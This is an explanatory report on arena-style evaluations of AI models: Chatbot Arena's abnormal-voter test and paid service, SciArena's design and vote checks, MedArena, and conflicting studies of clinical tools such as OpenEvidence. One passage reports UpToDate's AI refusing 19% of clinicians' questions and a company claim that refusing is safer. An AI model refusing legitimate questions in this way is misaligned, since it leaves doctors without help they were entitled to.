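In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues described one test for abnormal voters. It compares each vote with past votes on the same pair of models. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred B to A, a new vote for B has a *p-value* of about 0.1, meaning that one vote in ten would be at least as surprising. The test then combines a person's p-values:

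M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

People have different tastes, so one surprising vote proves nothing. But ten votes with p-values of 0.1 each give M = 46, which an ordinary voter would reach less than one time in a thousand. The test checks the total at several points in a person's voting history and uses a stricter threshold to account for the repeated checks.

The founders tried the test on 25 normal users and 25 abnormal users, who had sent highly repetitive or meaningless questions. At a strict setting, it caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. At a looser setting, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight normal users. The abnormal users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time.

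These error rates would be a problem on a large site, where most voters are presumably honest. If 1% of voters were abnormal, the strict setting would flag about 52 abnormal voters and 396 normal ones in every 10,000. The test may also flag honest people with unusual preferences, such as speakers of a language in which the usual winner performs badly. It is least effective against careful manipulators, who can hide a few dishonest votes among many ordinary ones. It also needs a long voting history, which the average user in the founders' data did not have.

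### A referee with paying customers

The Arena company now earns money from some of the developers it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling a service called AI Evaluations to model developers and other businesses. Customers receive a detailed analysis of a model's performance based on feedback from the site's users, according to IT之家.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's annualised revenue from paid evaluation, which projects recent income over a full year, had reached $100 million. It was $30 million in January, when the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

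This creates a conflict of interest. The company needs its ranking to be credible, but it also has a reason to keep large customers happy when it decides how many private versions they may test or how often their models appear. The paid service may also widen the gap in access to data, because a detailed report on what voters liked helps customers tune their next model. Singh and colleagues criticize the rules around the votes, over which the company has much more discretion, but do not accuse the site of altering the votes themselves.

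In its October funding announcement, LMArena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check AI models and said it was taking on that role. It had earlier said that it treats all models the same and that the community's votes decide the outcome. Outsiders can check how the scores are calculated but not the private tests, because the site leaves those battles out of its released data. Even before the paid service began, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classed Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator, meaning an organisation that hides some or all of its evaluation process.

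## How does SciArena collect and check votes from researchers?

SciArena was an arena for questions about scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise. Researchers at Yale University, New York University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it. The site opened to the public in July 2025 and closed on 15 July 2026, but its code and votes are still available.

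*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first reported 13,204 votes on 23 models, all cast by researchers the team had recruited. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 covers 44 models and more than 19,000 votes. The updated version of January 2026 covers 47 models and 20,832 votes, some of them from the public.

### From one question to two answers

One voter asked how LCOE differs from LCOA. LCOE is the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a power plant's lifetime. LCOA has more than one meaning, which later caused a problem.

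An OpenAI moderation model first checked every question and screened out harmful requests. SciArena then searched the literature with a system adapted from Scholar QA, Ai2's free tool for answering scientific questions. A language model (GPT-4o until 20 April 2025, then GPT-4.1) rewrote the question as search queries and turned any request for particular years, authors or journals into filters.

One search matched keywords in the abstracts of more than 100 million papers. The other retrieved relevant passages from 11.7 million full papers, which *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had divided into 285.6 million passages of at most 480 tokens. This second search weighted similarity of meaning at 60% and shared words at 40%, so it could find passages that used different terms from the question.

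SciArena kept up to 40 passages and 20 abstracts. Another model processed each text together with the question to score its relevance, then selected the 30 most relevant. Two randomly chosen models then received the question and the same 30 texts.

SciArena then gave each model a single instruction to pick out the relevant papers, answer the question and cite only papers from the list, by number. Scholar QA instead guides a single model through several steps at this stage, extracting quotations, planning an outline and writing one section at a time.

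Before voters saw the answers, SciArena used GPT-4.1 to convert them to plain text with one citation style. SciArena told it to remove bold text and other formatting, move citations to the end of their sentences and change as little else as possible. Chatbot Arena's style control estimates the effect of formatting after the vote, whereas SciArena removed most of the formatting beforehand. The conversion didn't equalise length, and voters still modestly preferred longer answers.

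If a sentence makes two claims and GPT-4.1 moves both citations after the second, the voter can't tell which paper supports which claim. GPT-4.1 didn't always move citations, though. Several of the answers Zhao and colleagues published still have them mid-sentence, next to the claims they support.

The voter then chose the better of two answers from unnamed models, or chose "tie" or "both are bad", and could add a comment. Like Chatbot Arena, SciArena fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and counted each draw as half a win for each model. This rule mattered less on SciArena because only 7% of the votes in the July 2025 data were draws, a far smaller share than on Chatbot Arena.

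### What the shared passages leave untested

Because both models receive the same 30 texts, the difference between their answers comes from how well each model selects, understands and combines the material. If each model had done its own search, the votes would have been harder to interpret, because they could have reflected a better search, better writing or both.

It also means the ranking doesn't measure how well models find papers. A model can't cite an important study from its training data if the search missed it. When the search returns the wrong papers, both answers get worse, and the vote goes to the model that uses those papers better.

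For the same reason, SciArena left out "deep research" systems, which search and read on their own for several minutes before writing a report. According to Ai2's web page about the project, *SciArena* (2025), the site was meant to compare standard models under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues add that these systems had daily limits and no public interface through which SciArena could run them.

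A user study from May 2025 suggests that search makes a noticeable difference, though it included only four researchers, too few to rank the tools they tried. They spent an hour with each tool and found SciArena's sources more relevant than those of ChatGPT's search mode and Perplexity, which sometimes cited blogs or news articles. The deep research systems from OpenAI and Google were slower, but their long reports were sometimes more useful for exploratory questions.

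The models' settings also affect the ranking. SciArena ran OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort and limited Anthropic's Claude models to 2,048 tokens of thinking before each answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models adjusted their thinking length automatically. Some models might have ranked higher with more time to think.

### From 102 recruited researchers to the public

Of the 102 recruited voters, 42 worked in engineering (including 15 in computer science), 28 in natural science, 16 in healthcare, and 16 in the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI tools for literature before. They all took a one-hour training session so that they would judge answers consistently.

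All 102 researchers were PhD or other graduate students, and only seven had more than ten publications. They could follow the literature in their fields but had less experience than senior researchers. Only three of the 16 in healthcare worked in clinical medicine, and the others came from fields such as pharmacy, public health and neuroscience. SciArena's healthcare ranking therefore reflects how researchers judge summaries of papers, which may differ from what a doctor needs when treating a patient.

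SciArena's recruited researchers cast an average of 129 votes each, compared with fewer than three per person in Chatbot Arena's early data. Each person's tastes therefore had much more influence on the ranking. The researchers also probably wrote some of their questions for the project, since it is unlikely that so many came up in their own work within three or four months.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the questions by type, using categories they developed from a sample of 200. About 35% asked for an explanation of a concept, 24% asked about the latest developments in a field and 23% about its challenges and limitations. Another 9% were about methods, and only 4% asked the models to find papers.

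After the public launch, anyone could vote. SciArena counted a vote if the user accepted its terms and passed the test for abnormal voters that Chatbot Arena's founders had developed. Neither condition required training in the question's field, so the later data come only partly from people known to be experts.

The test for abnormal voters was also poorly suited to the new audience because it requires a long voting history from each person. Ai2 counted 3,919 votes from 1,693 users by the time the site closed, an average of 2.3 each. The test also requires many earlier votes on the same pairs of models, but the 47 models in January 2026 formed 1,081 pairs, with an average of 19 votes per pair.

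Ai2's total of 3,919 votes is far below the 20,832 in the January 2026 version of the paper. Ai2 may have counted only votes cast on the public site, in which case at least 3,700 of the 7,628 votes added after July 2025 came from recruited voters. The paper doesn't separate the two groups, so readers can't compare a ranking by verified researchers with one by the public.

### Three checks on the votes

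Zhao and colleagues checked the votes in three ways:

| Check | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert | Another researcher with a similar background judged 400 battles, 100 from each field | 82% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
| Same voter again | Voters judged battles a second time after at least two weeks | 94% agreement, kappa 0.91 |
| Public votes | Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 votes themselves | 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable, 9% wrong |

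The second expert's judgments show that the votes were far from random. If every battle has an answer most experts would prefer, and each expert independently chooses it with the same probability, an agreement rate of 82% means that each expert chooses that answer about 90% of the time.

Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. With 100 battles per field, chance could easily produce a gap this large, though more disagreement in the humanities would not be surprising.

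The kappa of 0.76 is higher than an ordinary Cohen's kappa would be because Zhao and colleagues used a weighted version, which treats a disagreement between "A" and "tie" as less serious than one between "A" and "B". If the 400 battles had the same mix of votes as the July 2025 data, the ordinary kappa would be about 0.68, which is still well above chance.

Two experts can agree and both be wrong, since a long answer with precise terms may impress them both, and both may accept a citation without opening the paper. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that voters had access to the cited sources, but neither check shows how often voters read them.

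The repeat votes test whether voters were careless or acted on a passing mood. Voters who judged the same battle again changed their vote 6% of the time, while two different experts disagreed 18% of the time. The voters' inconsistency alone would make two experts with the same preferences disagree on about 6% of battles, which is about a third of the observed disagreement. Most of the rest probably comes from lasting differences in what experts know or value.

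Some voters may have remembered their first choice after two weeks, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Consistency also doesn't rule out bias, since someone who always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on this check.

Only the third check covers the public votes. It suggests that most public voters had sensible reasons for their choices, but the sample was only 133 votes, so the true share of wrong votes could be from about 5% to 15%. The reviewers had built the platform, so they weren't independent.

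The 9% of votes judged wrong isn't comparable with the 18% disagreement between experts, because checking whether someone else's vote is reasonable is a more lenient test than choosing an answer independently. When two answers are about equally good, either choice can be reasonable. If a second expert had chosen between the same answers without seeing the public votes, the public voters could have been compared directly with the recruited researchers.

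### o3 stayed first

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, led both versions of the ranking:

| | July 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First overall | o3 (1172.5 points) | o3 (1151 points) |
| Second overall | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Third overall | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| First in natural science | o3 | o3 |
| First in engineering | o3 | o3 |
| First in healthcare | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
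| First in humanities and social sciences | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |

The leaders by field for January 2026 come from the paper's table of results, which its text partly contradicts.

In July 2025, o3 led Claude Opus 4 by 92 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 63% in their battles. The lead varied by field: it was 127 points in engineering but only 19 in healthcare, where the predicted win rate was 53%. New models and votes could easily erase a lead that small, so the change of leader in healthcare isn't surprising.

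o3's score fell by about 21 points between the two versions, but this doesn't mean that its answers became worse. The 23 scores of July 2025 average exactly 1000, so each score shows how far a model is above or below the average model in the ranking. If the January scores use the same scale, o3 would lose points simply because stronger models had joined.

Hou and colleagues later analysed 12,249 decisive votes from the July 2025 data. They estimated the models' strengths with a different statistical method, which also accounted for the subject, the type of question and features of the answers such as length and citations. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's, so the order of the models doesn't depend much on the method. Both rankings use the same votes, so this comparison doesn't test whether the votes are reliable.

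When the site closed in July 2026, o3 was still first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5. Ai2's report on the final ranking names only models from 2025, so it is not a basis for choosing o3 over models released since. o3's lead over GPT-5, a later model from the same company, is more surprising. One possible reason is that SciArena used a fixed search, so newer models could not earn votes by finding better sources.

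### Why answers won or lost

Zhao and colleagues examined 200 battles between o3 and other leading models, mainly in engineering. They concluded that o3 described the cited papers in more detail, used more precise technical terms, organised its answers more clearly and covered the topics more fully.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge such detail. A voter asked about statistical models of polysemy, where a word has several meanings. Both o3 and Claude Opus 4 cited the same study of how young children's vocabulary develops, but Claude wrote that growth in polysemy slows at about 31 months of age, while o3 put the change near 32 months. Zhao and colleagues praise o3 for explaining how the study measured polysemy but don't mention the different ages. Both may be roundings of the same figure, but a voter would have to open the study to find out.

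Another example question was which open-source tools people use most to forecast cloud computing load. Gemini 2.5 Flash warned that the papers rarely named widely adopted tools. o3 listed more tools and called them the most commonly adopted. The analysis praises o3's broader coverage but doesn't discuss whether the papers supported its claim that these tools were the most common. If they didn't, Gemini's caution was a strength.

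Users explained their votes in 985 comments on the site. Ai2 found that 23.4% of the comments mentioned the quality of the citations, including whether the papers existed and were relevant. Completeness and depth came up in 19.1%, whether the response answered the question directly in 16.3%, and structure and readability in 13.2%.

Only 5.0% of the comments mentioned factual accuracy. That doesn't mean the answers were accurate or users didn't care, since people can only comment on errors they notice. Some complaints about invented papers may also have counted as comments on citation quality.

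To study failures, Zhao and colleagues selected battles in which the voter had rejected both answers or a top-three model had lost. They analysed 100 of these and found five common kinds of failure:

| Failure | Topic of the question | Problem with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not answering the question | How precision nutrition is changing research on poultry feed | It described the benefits and technology of precision feeding but not how the research had changed |
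| Conflict with the cited papers | Whether researchers expanded old partnerships or formed new ones during the pandemic | It cited a study of emergency managers as evidence about researchers |
| Lack of detail | Literary devices that represent technological progress in cyberpunk fiction | It relied mainly on one character and didn't explain how the devices work in the story |
| Misunderstood terms | The difference between LCOE and LCOA | It explained the wrong meaning of LCOA |
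| Incoherent structure | The best plants for treating different kinds of wastewater | It listed species and removal rates without explaining which plants suit which wastewater |

None of the five published examples comes from a model that was in the top three in July 2025, so they may not be typical of how the best models fail.

The pandemic answer, by Meta's Llama 4 Scout, cited a real paper on collaboration during the pandemic to support its claim that researchers tended to expand existing partnerships. But the paper was about how emergency managers in the United States prepared for hurricanes. Such an error is easy to miss. The answer's mention of emergency management might have made a careful reader suspicious, but the reader could have confirmed the mistake only by checking the paper.

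Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer about LCOA is harder to classify as a failure. It explained the term as the levelised cost of ammonia. Zhao and colleagues marked this as wrong because the intended meaning was the levelised cost of abatement, the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. But the question gave only the abbreviation, and the passages SciArena supplied included papers on the cost of ammonia. The misunderstanding may have started with the question or the search, and a better answer would have explained both meanings.

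## What happened when clinicians did the voting?

In March 2025, researchers from Stanford University and elsewhere opened MedArena, an arena for licensed clinicians. The clinicians ask about drug doses, diagnoses and letters to insurers, whereas SciArena's voters asked about research papers. The founders' March 2026 paper, *MedArena*, reports that 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models by 1 November 2025.

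The ranking leaves out AI tools made for doctors. Two studies in June 2026 compared such tools with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

### Who could vote, and on which models

Clinicians in the United States can sign in to MedArena through Doximity, a professional network that links each account to a licensed clinician. They can also enter their National Provider Identifier, the number assigned to US healthcare providers, which MedArena verifies. Clinicians in other countries have to supply credentials such as a national ID, but MedArena doesn't verify those credentials.

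Of the users, 62% had held a clinical licence for at least five years and 19% for more than 20. Over 84% of those who stated their credentials were doctors. The others included physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

A licensed clinician may lack the expertise to judge a particular answer. MedArena doesn't match questions to clinicians' specialties, so a cardiologist can ask about a rash and then vote on the answers.

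Battles work much as they do on Chatbot Arena, but voters can also explain their choice in a comment or ask two new models the same question after voting.

MedArena asks users not to enter information that could identify patients, because the models run on public services that don't comply with US health privacy law. The votes therefore don't show how well models handle a complicated case with a full patient record.

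The founders chose 12 commercially available models: four each from Google and OpenAI, three based on Meta's Llama and one from Anthropic. Unlike on Chatbot Arena, developers couldn't test private versions. Three of the models could search the web and cite sources, so a vote could reflect better search as well as better writing. SciArena avoided this by giving both models the same texts.

### What clinicians asked

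The founders used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the questions by type:

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge and evidence | About a third | How common inflammatory bowel disease is in the United Kingdom |
| Treatment and guidelines | About a third | How to adjust insulin for a patient with type 2 diabetes and repeated low blood sugar |
| Clinical cases and diagnosis | About a fifth | What to do next for a healthy 50-year-old after a first seizure |
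| Patient communication, documentation and other | The rest | A letter appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart failure drug |

Only the first type resembles the factual questions in MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models before voting, which a multiple-choice test can't capture.

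Some of the questions did not come from clinicians' daily work. One describes a 22-year-old college student with a neat list of symptoms, and another opens with a medical resident who wants help explaining headaches to patients. Some clinicians were probably testing the models with cases they already knew. Those clinicians could judge accuracy better, but their questions are weaker evidence of what clinicians need from AI.

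### The ranking of November 2025

The paper's text and tables disagree on some ratings, so these figures all come from its main table:

| Rank | Model | Bradley–Terry score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 1128 | 1093–1173 |
| 2 | GPT-4o, November 2024 version (OpenAI) | 1103 | 1074–1138 |
| 3 | Sonar Large (Perplexity, based on Llama 3.1) | 1021 | 983–1064 |
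| 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 1007 | 959–1056 |
| 5 | o3-mini (OpenAI) | 992 | 955–1040 |
| 6 | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 989 | 939–1041 |
| 7 | o1 (OpenAI) | 981 | 934–1033 |
| 8 | Llama 3.2 90B Vision (Meta) | 952 | 899–1008 |
| 9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 865 | 812–921 |
| 10 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 792 | 541–943 |

The leader has 1110 points in the text but 1139 in a supplementary table. The text also places Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top three, although neither table includes it. The founders excluded two models from the main table because those models had too few votes.

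With so few votes, only large differences in score mean much. The leader's 25-point lead over GPT-4o predicts a win rate of just under 54% and could easily be due to chance. The top two models were clearly ahead of most of the field, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly behind most of it. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored well below the company's simpler GPT-4o.

Clinicians cast most of the votes in the first two months. Stanford reported more than 1,200 in its account of *MedArena* on 24 April 2025, and fewer than 400 more arrived in the following six months. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The ranking therefore shows what clinicians preferred in 2025, but it is not a guide to choosing a model now.

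The founders also caution that a wrong but persuasive answer may win. Some voters did catch serious mistakes. One rejected both answers about a microscope image, partly because one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver. A voter who couldn't read the image might have chosen the more confident description.

Jeff Tangney, Doximity's chief executive, co-authored the paper, and Doximity has its own AI tool for doctors, DoxGPT. MedArena's ranking couldn't favour DoxGPT because the founders left it out, along with its competitor OpenEvidence. They excluded both because neither offered an API, an interface through which another program can send questions. As a result, MedArena couldn't show whether doctors would prefer a specialised tool to a general model.

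### Real-POCQi: specialists preferred OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and bases its answers on what it finds. In June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues) compared it with three general models that could search the web: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers called their dataset Real-POCQi, short for "real-world point-of-care queries". It contains 620 questions that doctors asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. One doctor asked how soon after giving birth a woman with prediabetes should have her blood sugar tested again. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, summaries or paperwork. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each question slightly to protect privacy.

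The graders were 149 practising physicians in 36 US states. Each received questions from their own specialty, which MedArena didn't ensure. They saw answers from two of the four systems, without names and in identical formatting. On each of five dimensions, they could rate one answer much better or somewhat better, or the two about equal.

The main result is the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins 45%, loses 20% and ties 35% has a win difference of 25 points. In the main analysis, where graders saw the text without citations, only OpenEvidence had a positive result on every dimension:

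| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

If ties count as half a win, as on Chatbot Arena, OpenEvidence earned about 62% of the available points for accuracy. That corresponds to a lead of roughly 88 rating points over its average opponent, which is a large gap for a public ranking.

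However, many of the individual differences were small. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and graders called the other 40% about equal. When Feng and colleagues counted only the "much better" votes as wins, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

The largest margin, for quality of sources, is hard to interpret. Graders in the main analysis couldn't see the citations, so they had to judge the sources from the text, such as the guidelines or trials it mentioned. They may also have carried over a good general impression from one dimension to the next. Among another group of graders, who saw the citations, OpenEvidence's margin for sources rose to 59.3 points.

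Two physicians who judged the same pair often differed. Feng and colleagues counted votes at most one step apart on the five-point scale as agreement, and by this lenient standard the physicians agreed on 74–77% of comparisons. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four dimensions and only 0.09 for ease of verification. SciArena's experts reached 0.76 on a similar measure. Random disagreement would shrink OpenEvidence's lead but not create one, so the low agreement is a stronger reason to doubt single votes than to doubt the overall result.

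The selection of graders is a greater concern. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it on accuracy by a win difference of 33.8 points. Graders without an account also preferred it, by 22.6 points, so familiarity with the tool can't explain the whole lead.

Longer answers didn't explain OpenEvidence's wins either. Its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it still won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer, which may have contributed to its last-place finish.

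### The *Nature Medicine* study: general models came out ahead

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had found the opposite. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) first presented their comparison, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a much-revised version on 12 June 2026. The revised version tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant built on a widely used medical reference work, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

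Two of the three tests involved no human voters. One used 500 questions from MedQA, and the other used 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The general models did better on both.

The first version had relied on these benchmarks alone. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only judge, and that another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of the three general models they were testing, so the judges could still favour answers that resembled their own.

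The researchers therefore added a test with human graders, which they now regard as their main evidence. It used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

The general models averaged 3.62 (Gemini), 3.54 (GPT) and 3.52 (Claude). The clinical tools averaged 3.24 (OpenEvidence) and 3.17 (UpToDate). Google's AI Overview, the free summary shown with search results, scored 3.27. All 12 physicians rated the general models higher than the clinical tools overall, although they often disagreed on how to score the same answer.

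OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, its scores on the other three averaged about 3.37. That is still below the general models' overall scores, so poor clarity explains only part of the gap.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports a response from the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate. He said that the study confused clinical quality with answers that merely sound complete, and argued that refusing a risky or vague question may be safer. Whether it is safer depends on the question, because a refusal also leaves the doctor without help.

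The physicians did not flag significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system's answers. But a test with 100 questions could easily miss differences in rare but serious errors.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Real-POCQi | *Nature Medicine* study |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of NYU Langone's GPT |
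| Graders | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | 12 physicians, with no known matching |
| Task | Compare two answers | Rate each answer from 1 to 4 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | API, June 2026 | Website, February 2026 |
| Formatting | Identical for all systems | Each system's own |
| GPT and Claude versions | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |

Each set of questions came from people who had chosen one of the competing products. Doctors may go to OpenEvidence with the questions it answers well, and to GPT with others. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher who took part in neither study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

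Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, pointed to question length, telling Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions. Palmer adds that the questions in Real-POCQi were far longer. The random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published doesn't fit this description well, since the longest has only 30 words.

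The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench and still disagreed. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points for accuracy and by 18.8 to 27.6 points on the other dimensions. The NYU team used AI judges on the same benchmark, and the general models came out ahead. OpenEvidence's margins with physicians were smaller on HealthBench than on its own questions, which suggests that its own questions favored it somewhat, though the drop in its accuracy margin could be due to chance.

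How researchers obtained and displayed the answers may matter more. The NYU team had to type every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, and it kept each system's own layout because doctors would see it in practice. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API, partly to avoid formatting errors and cut-off text, and displayed all answers in the same format. An answer that was hard to follow on the website could therefore lose points at NYU but look as clear as the other answers in Real-POCQi.

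The two studies' criteria also favoured different systems. The NYU physicians rated clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest dimension, but not source quality, its strongest in Real-POCQi. However, both studies asked about accuracy and completeness, and OpenEvidence led Real-POCQi on both criteria.

Comparing two answers can also produce different results from rating each one separately. A physician who sees only one answer may give it full marks, and notice that something is missing only when another answer includes it. But changing the method would rarely reverse a ranking unless it also changed what the graders paid attention to.

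Real-POCQi had a larger and more varied group of physicians, and its graders had the right specialty, which should help them notice more factual errors. But the NYU graders were assigned to answers at random and weren't recruited through an email from OpenEvidence, so they were less likely to be fans of the product.

The reversal may have happened because OpenEvidence improved between February and June. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared in both studies and went from clearly ahead of OpenEvidence to clearly behind it. New versions of GPT and Claude don't explain the reversal, since newer general models should have done better against OpenEvidence. For the two benchmarks, the NYU team compared even older OpenEvidence answers, from September 2025, with those of the general models of February 2026.

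A third comparison supports the idea that the method of access matters. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from 100 written cases based on doctors' requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an AI grader checked each system's advice against those ratings. In the July 2026 version, every clinical tool tested both ways scored lower when researchers entered the cases by hand than when they used an API. The two rounds were run at slightly different times, so updates to the tools may explain some of the difference.

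Palmer reports that in the API tests, the four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The four tools included OpenEvidence but not UpToDate. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up. This result agrees with Real-POCQi and doesn't depend on which answer a physician prefers. But the scoring rewards advice that covers every important action, which may not be what a doctor wants when asking a quick question.

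These comparisons don't show that either kind of system is better for medicine in general. The evidence favors OpenEvidence on specialist questions when doctors see its answers in a clean format, but the NYU result is a reason for caution about the product as it appeared on the website in February. Researchers could test the explanations directly by having physicians rate the same answers with both methods, since Feng and colleagues have released their questions and answers and the NYU team has published its rating scale.

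### Company ties and replies

OpenEvidence was closely involved in the study that it won. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared, and that they published their results less than two weeks later. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, sent out the survey and paid the physicians.

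None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the votes without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't correct bias in the choice of questions or in who responded. Others can check the answers using the public data, but not the full pool of questions from which OpenEvidence drew the sample.

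The company also accused the NYU researchers of a large undisclosed conflict of interest, and asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction of the study and a public apology. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence claims that the researchers had asked for its API to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require. His reply did not address the alleged request.

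OpenEvidence objects on scientific grounds that general models may have seen MedQA and HealthBench during training. This is a fair criticism of the two benchmarks, and the NYU researchers acknowledge the risk, but it doesn't apply to the 100 questions from their own hospital, which had never been public. Because those questions are private, however, outsiders can't check how the team selected them. UpToDate criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce.

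The companies have also advertised favourable results. After the July version of the NOHARM study, Doximity announced that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although Wu and colleagues had found no statistically significant differences among the clinical tools.

### The missing evidence about patients

None of these studies measured whether patients recovered faster or had fewer complications. The physicians in Real-POCQi judged which answer was more useful for good care, but they didn't use the answers to treat patients.

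Wu and colleagues tested how AI affects doctors' decisions. In a randomised study, 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, but they left out many good recommendations that the AI had given them. Many AI systems scored higher alone than the physicians did with AI. An answer that wins a vote may therefore improve a doctor's decision less than its quality suggests. The study used written cases, so it can't show what would have happened to a patient.

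Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Oermann suggests large studies comparing patients whose doctors have access to AI with patients whose doctors don't. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, proposes comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that happened to adopt different tools. Those hospitals may differ in many other ways, which researchers would have to account for.

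A randomised trial would deal with that problem better, but it can take years. Jonathan Chen, a senior author of the NOHARM study, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can finish. By the time a hospital learned that a tool helped patients, the company could have replaced the version used in the trial.

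## How has voting been adapted to other kinds of professional work?

A single vote works well for a short chat answer, which a voter can read in a minute and judge as a whole, but less well for longer or more specialised work. For example, a literature review can cover the right papers but organise them badly, and a tutor can please a student by doing the homework. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore changed what voters compare and what they vote on.

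### Five verdicts on a literature review

A literature review summarises the research on a topic and points out what is still unknown. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare whole drafts of such reviews. The team recruited 105 people with experience writing papers on AI, asked about their research areas and publications, and gave them topics they knew.

SciArena's voters asked their own questions, whereas LitReview Arena took its topics from a pool of more than 3,000 survey papers on AI, each with over 50 citations. A language model reduced each survey to one topic, and the systems then wrote a literature review on that topic. This ensured that the topics mattered to researchers, but the voters didn't need the reviews for their own work.

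The ballot had five questions, much like the physicians' ratings of OpenEvidence. Voters judged which draft covered the literature better, which supported its claims better, which organised earlier work better, which suggested better research directions, and which would be the better starting point for a researcher. They could answer each question with "tie" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices in writing. The instructions warned them not to mistake a long list of references for good coverage.

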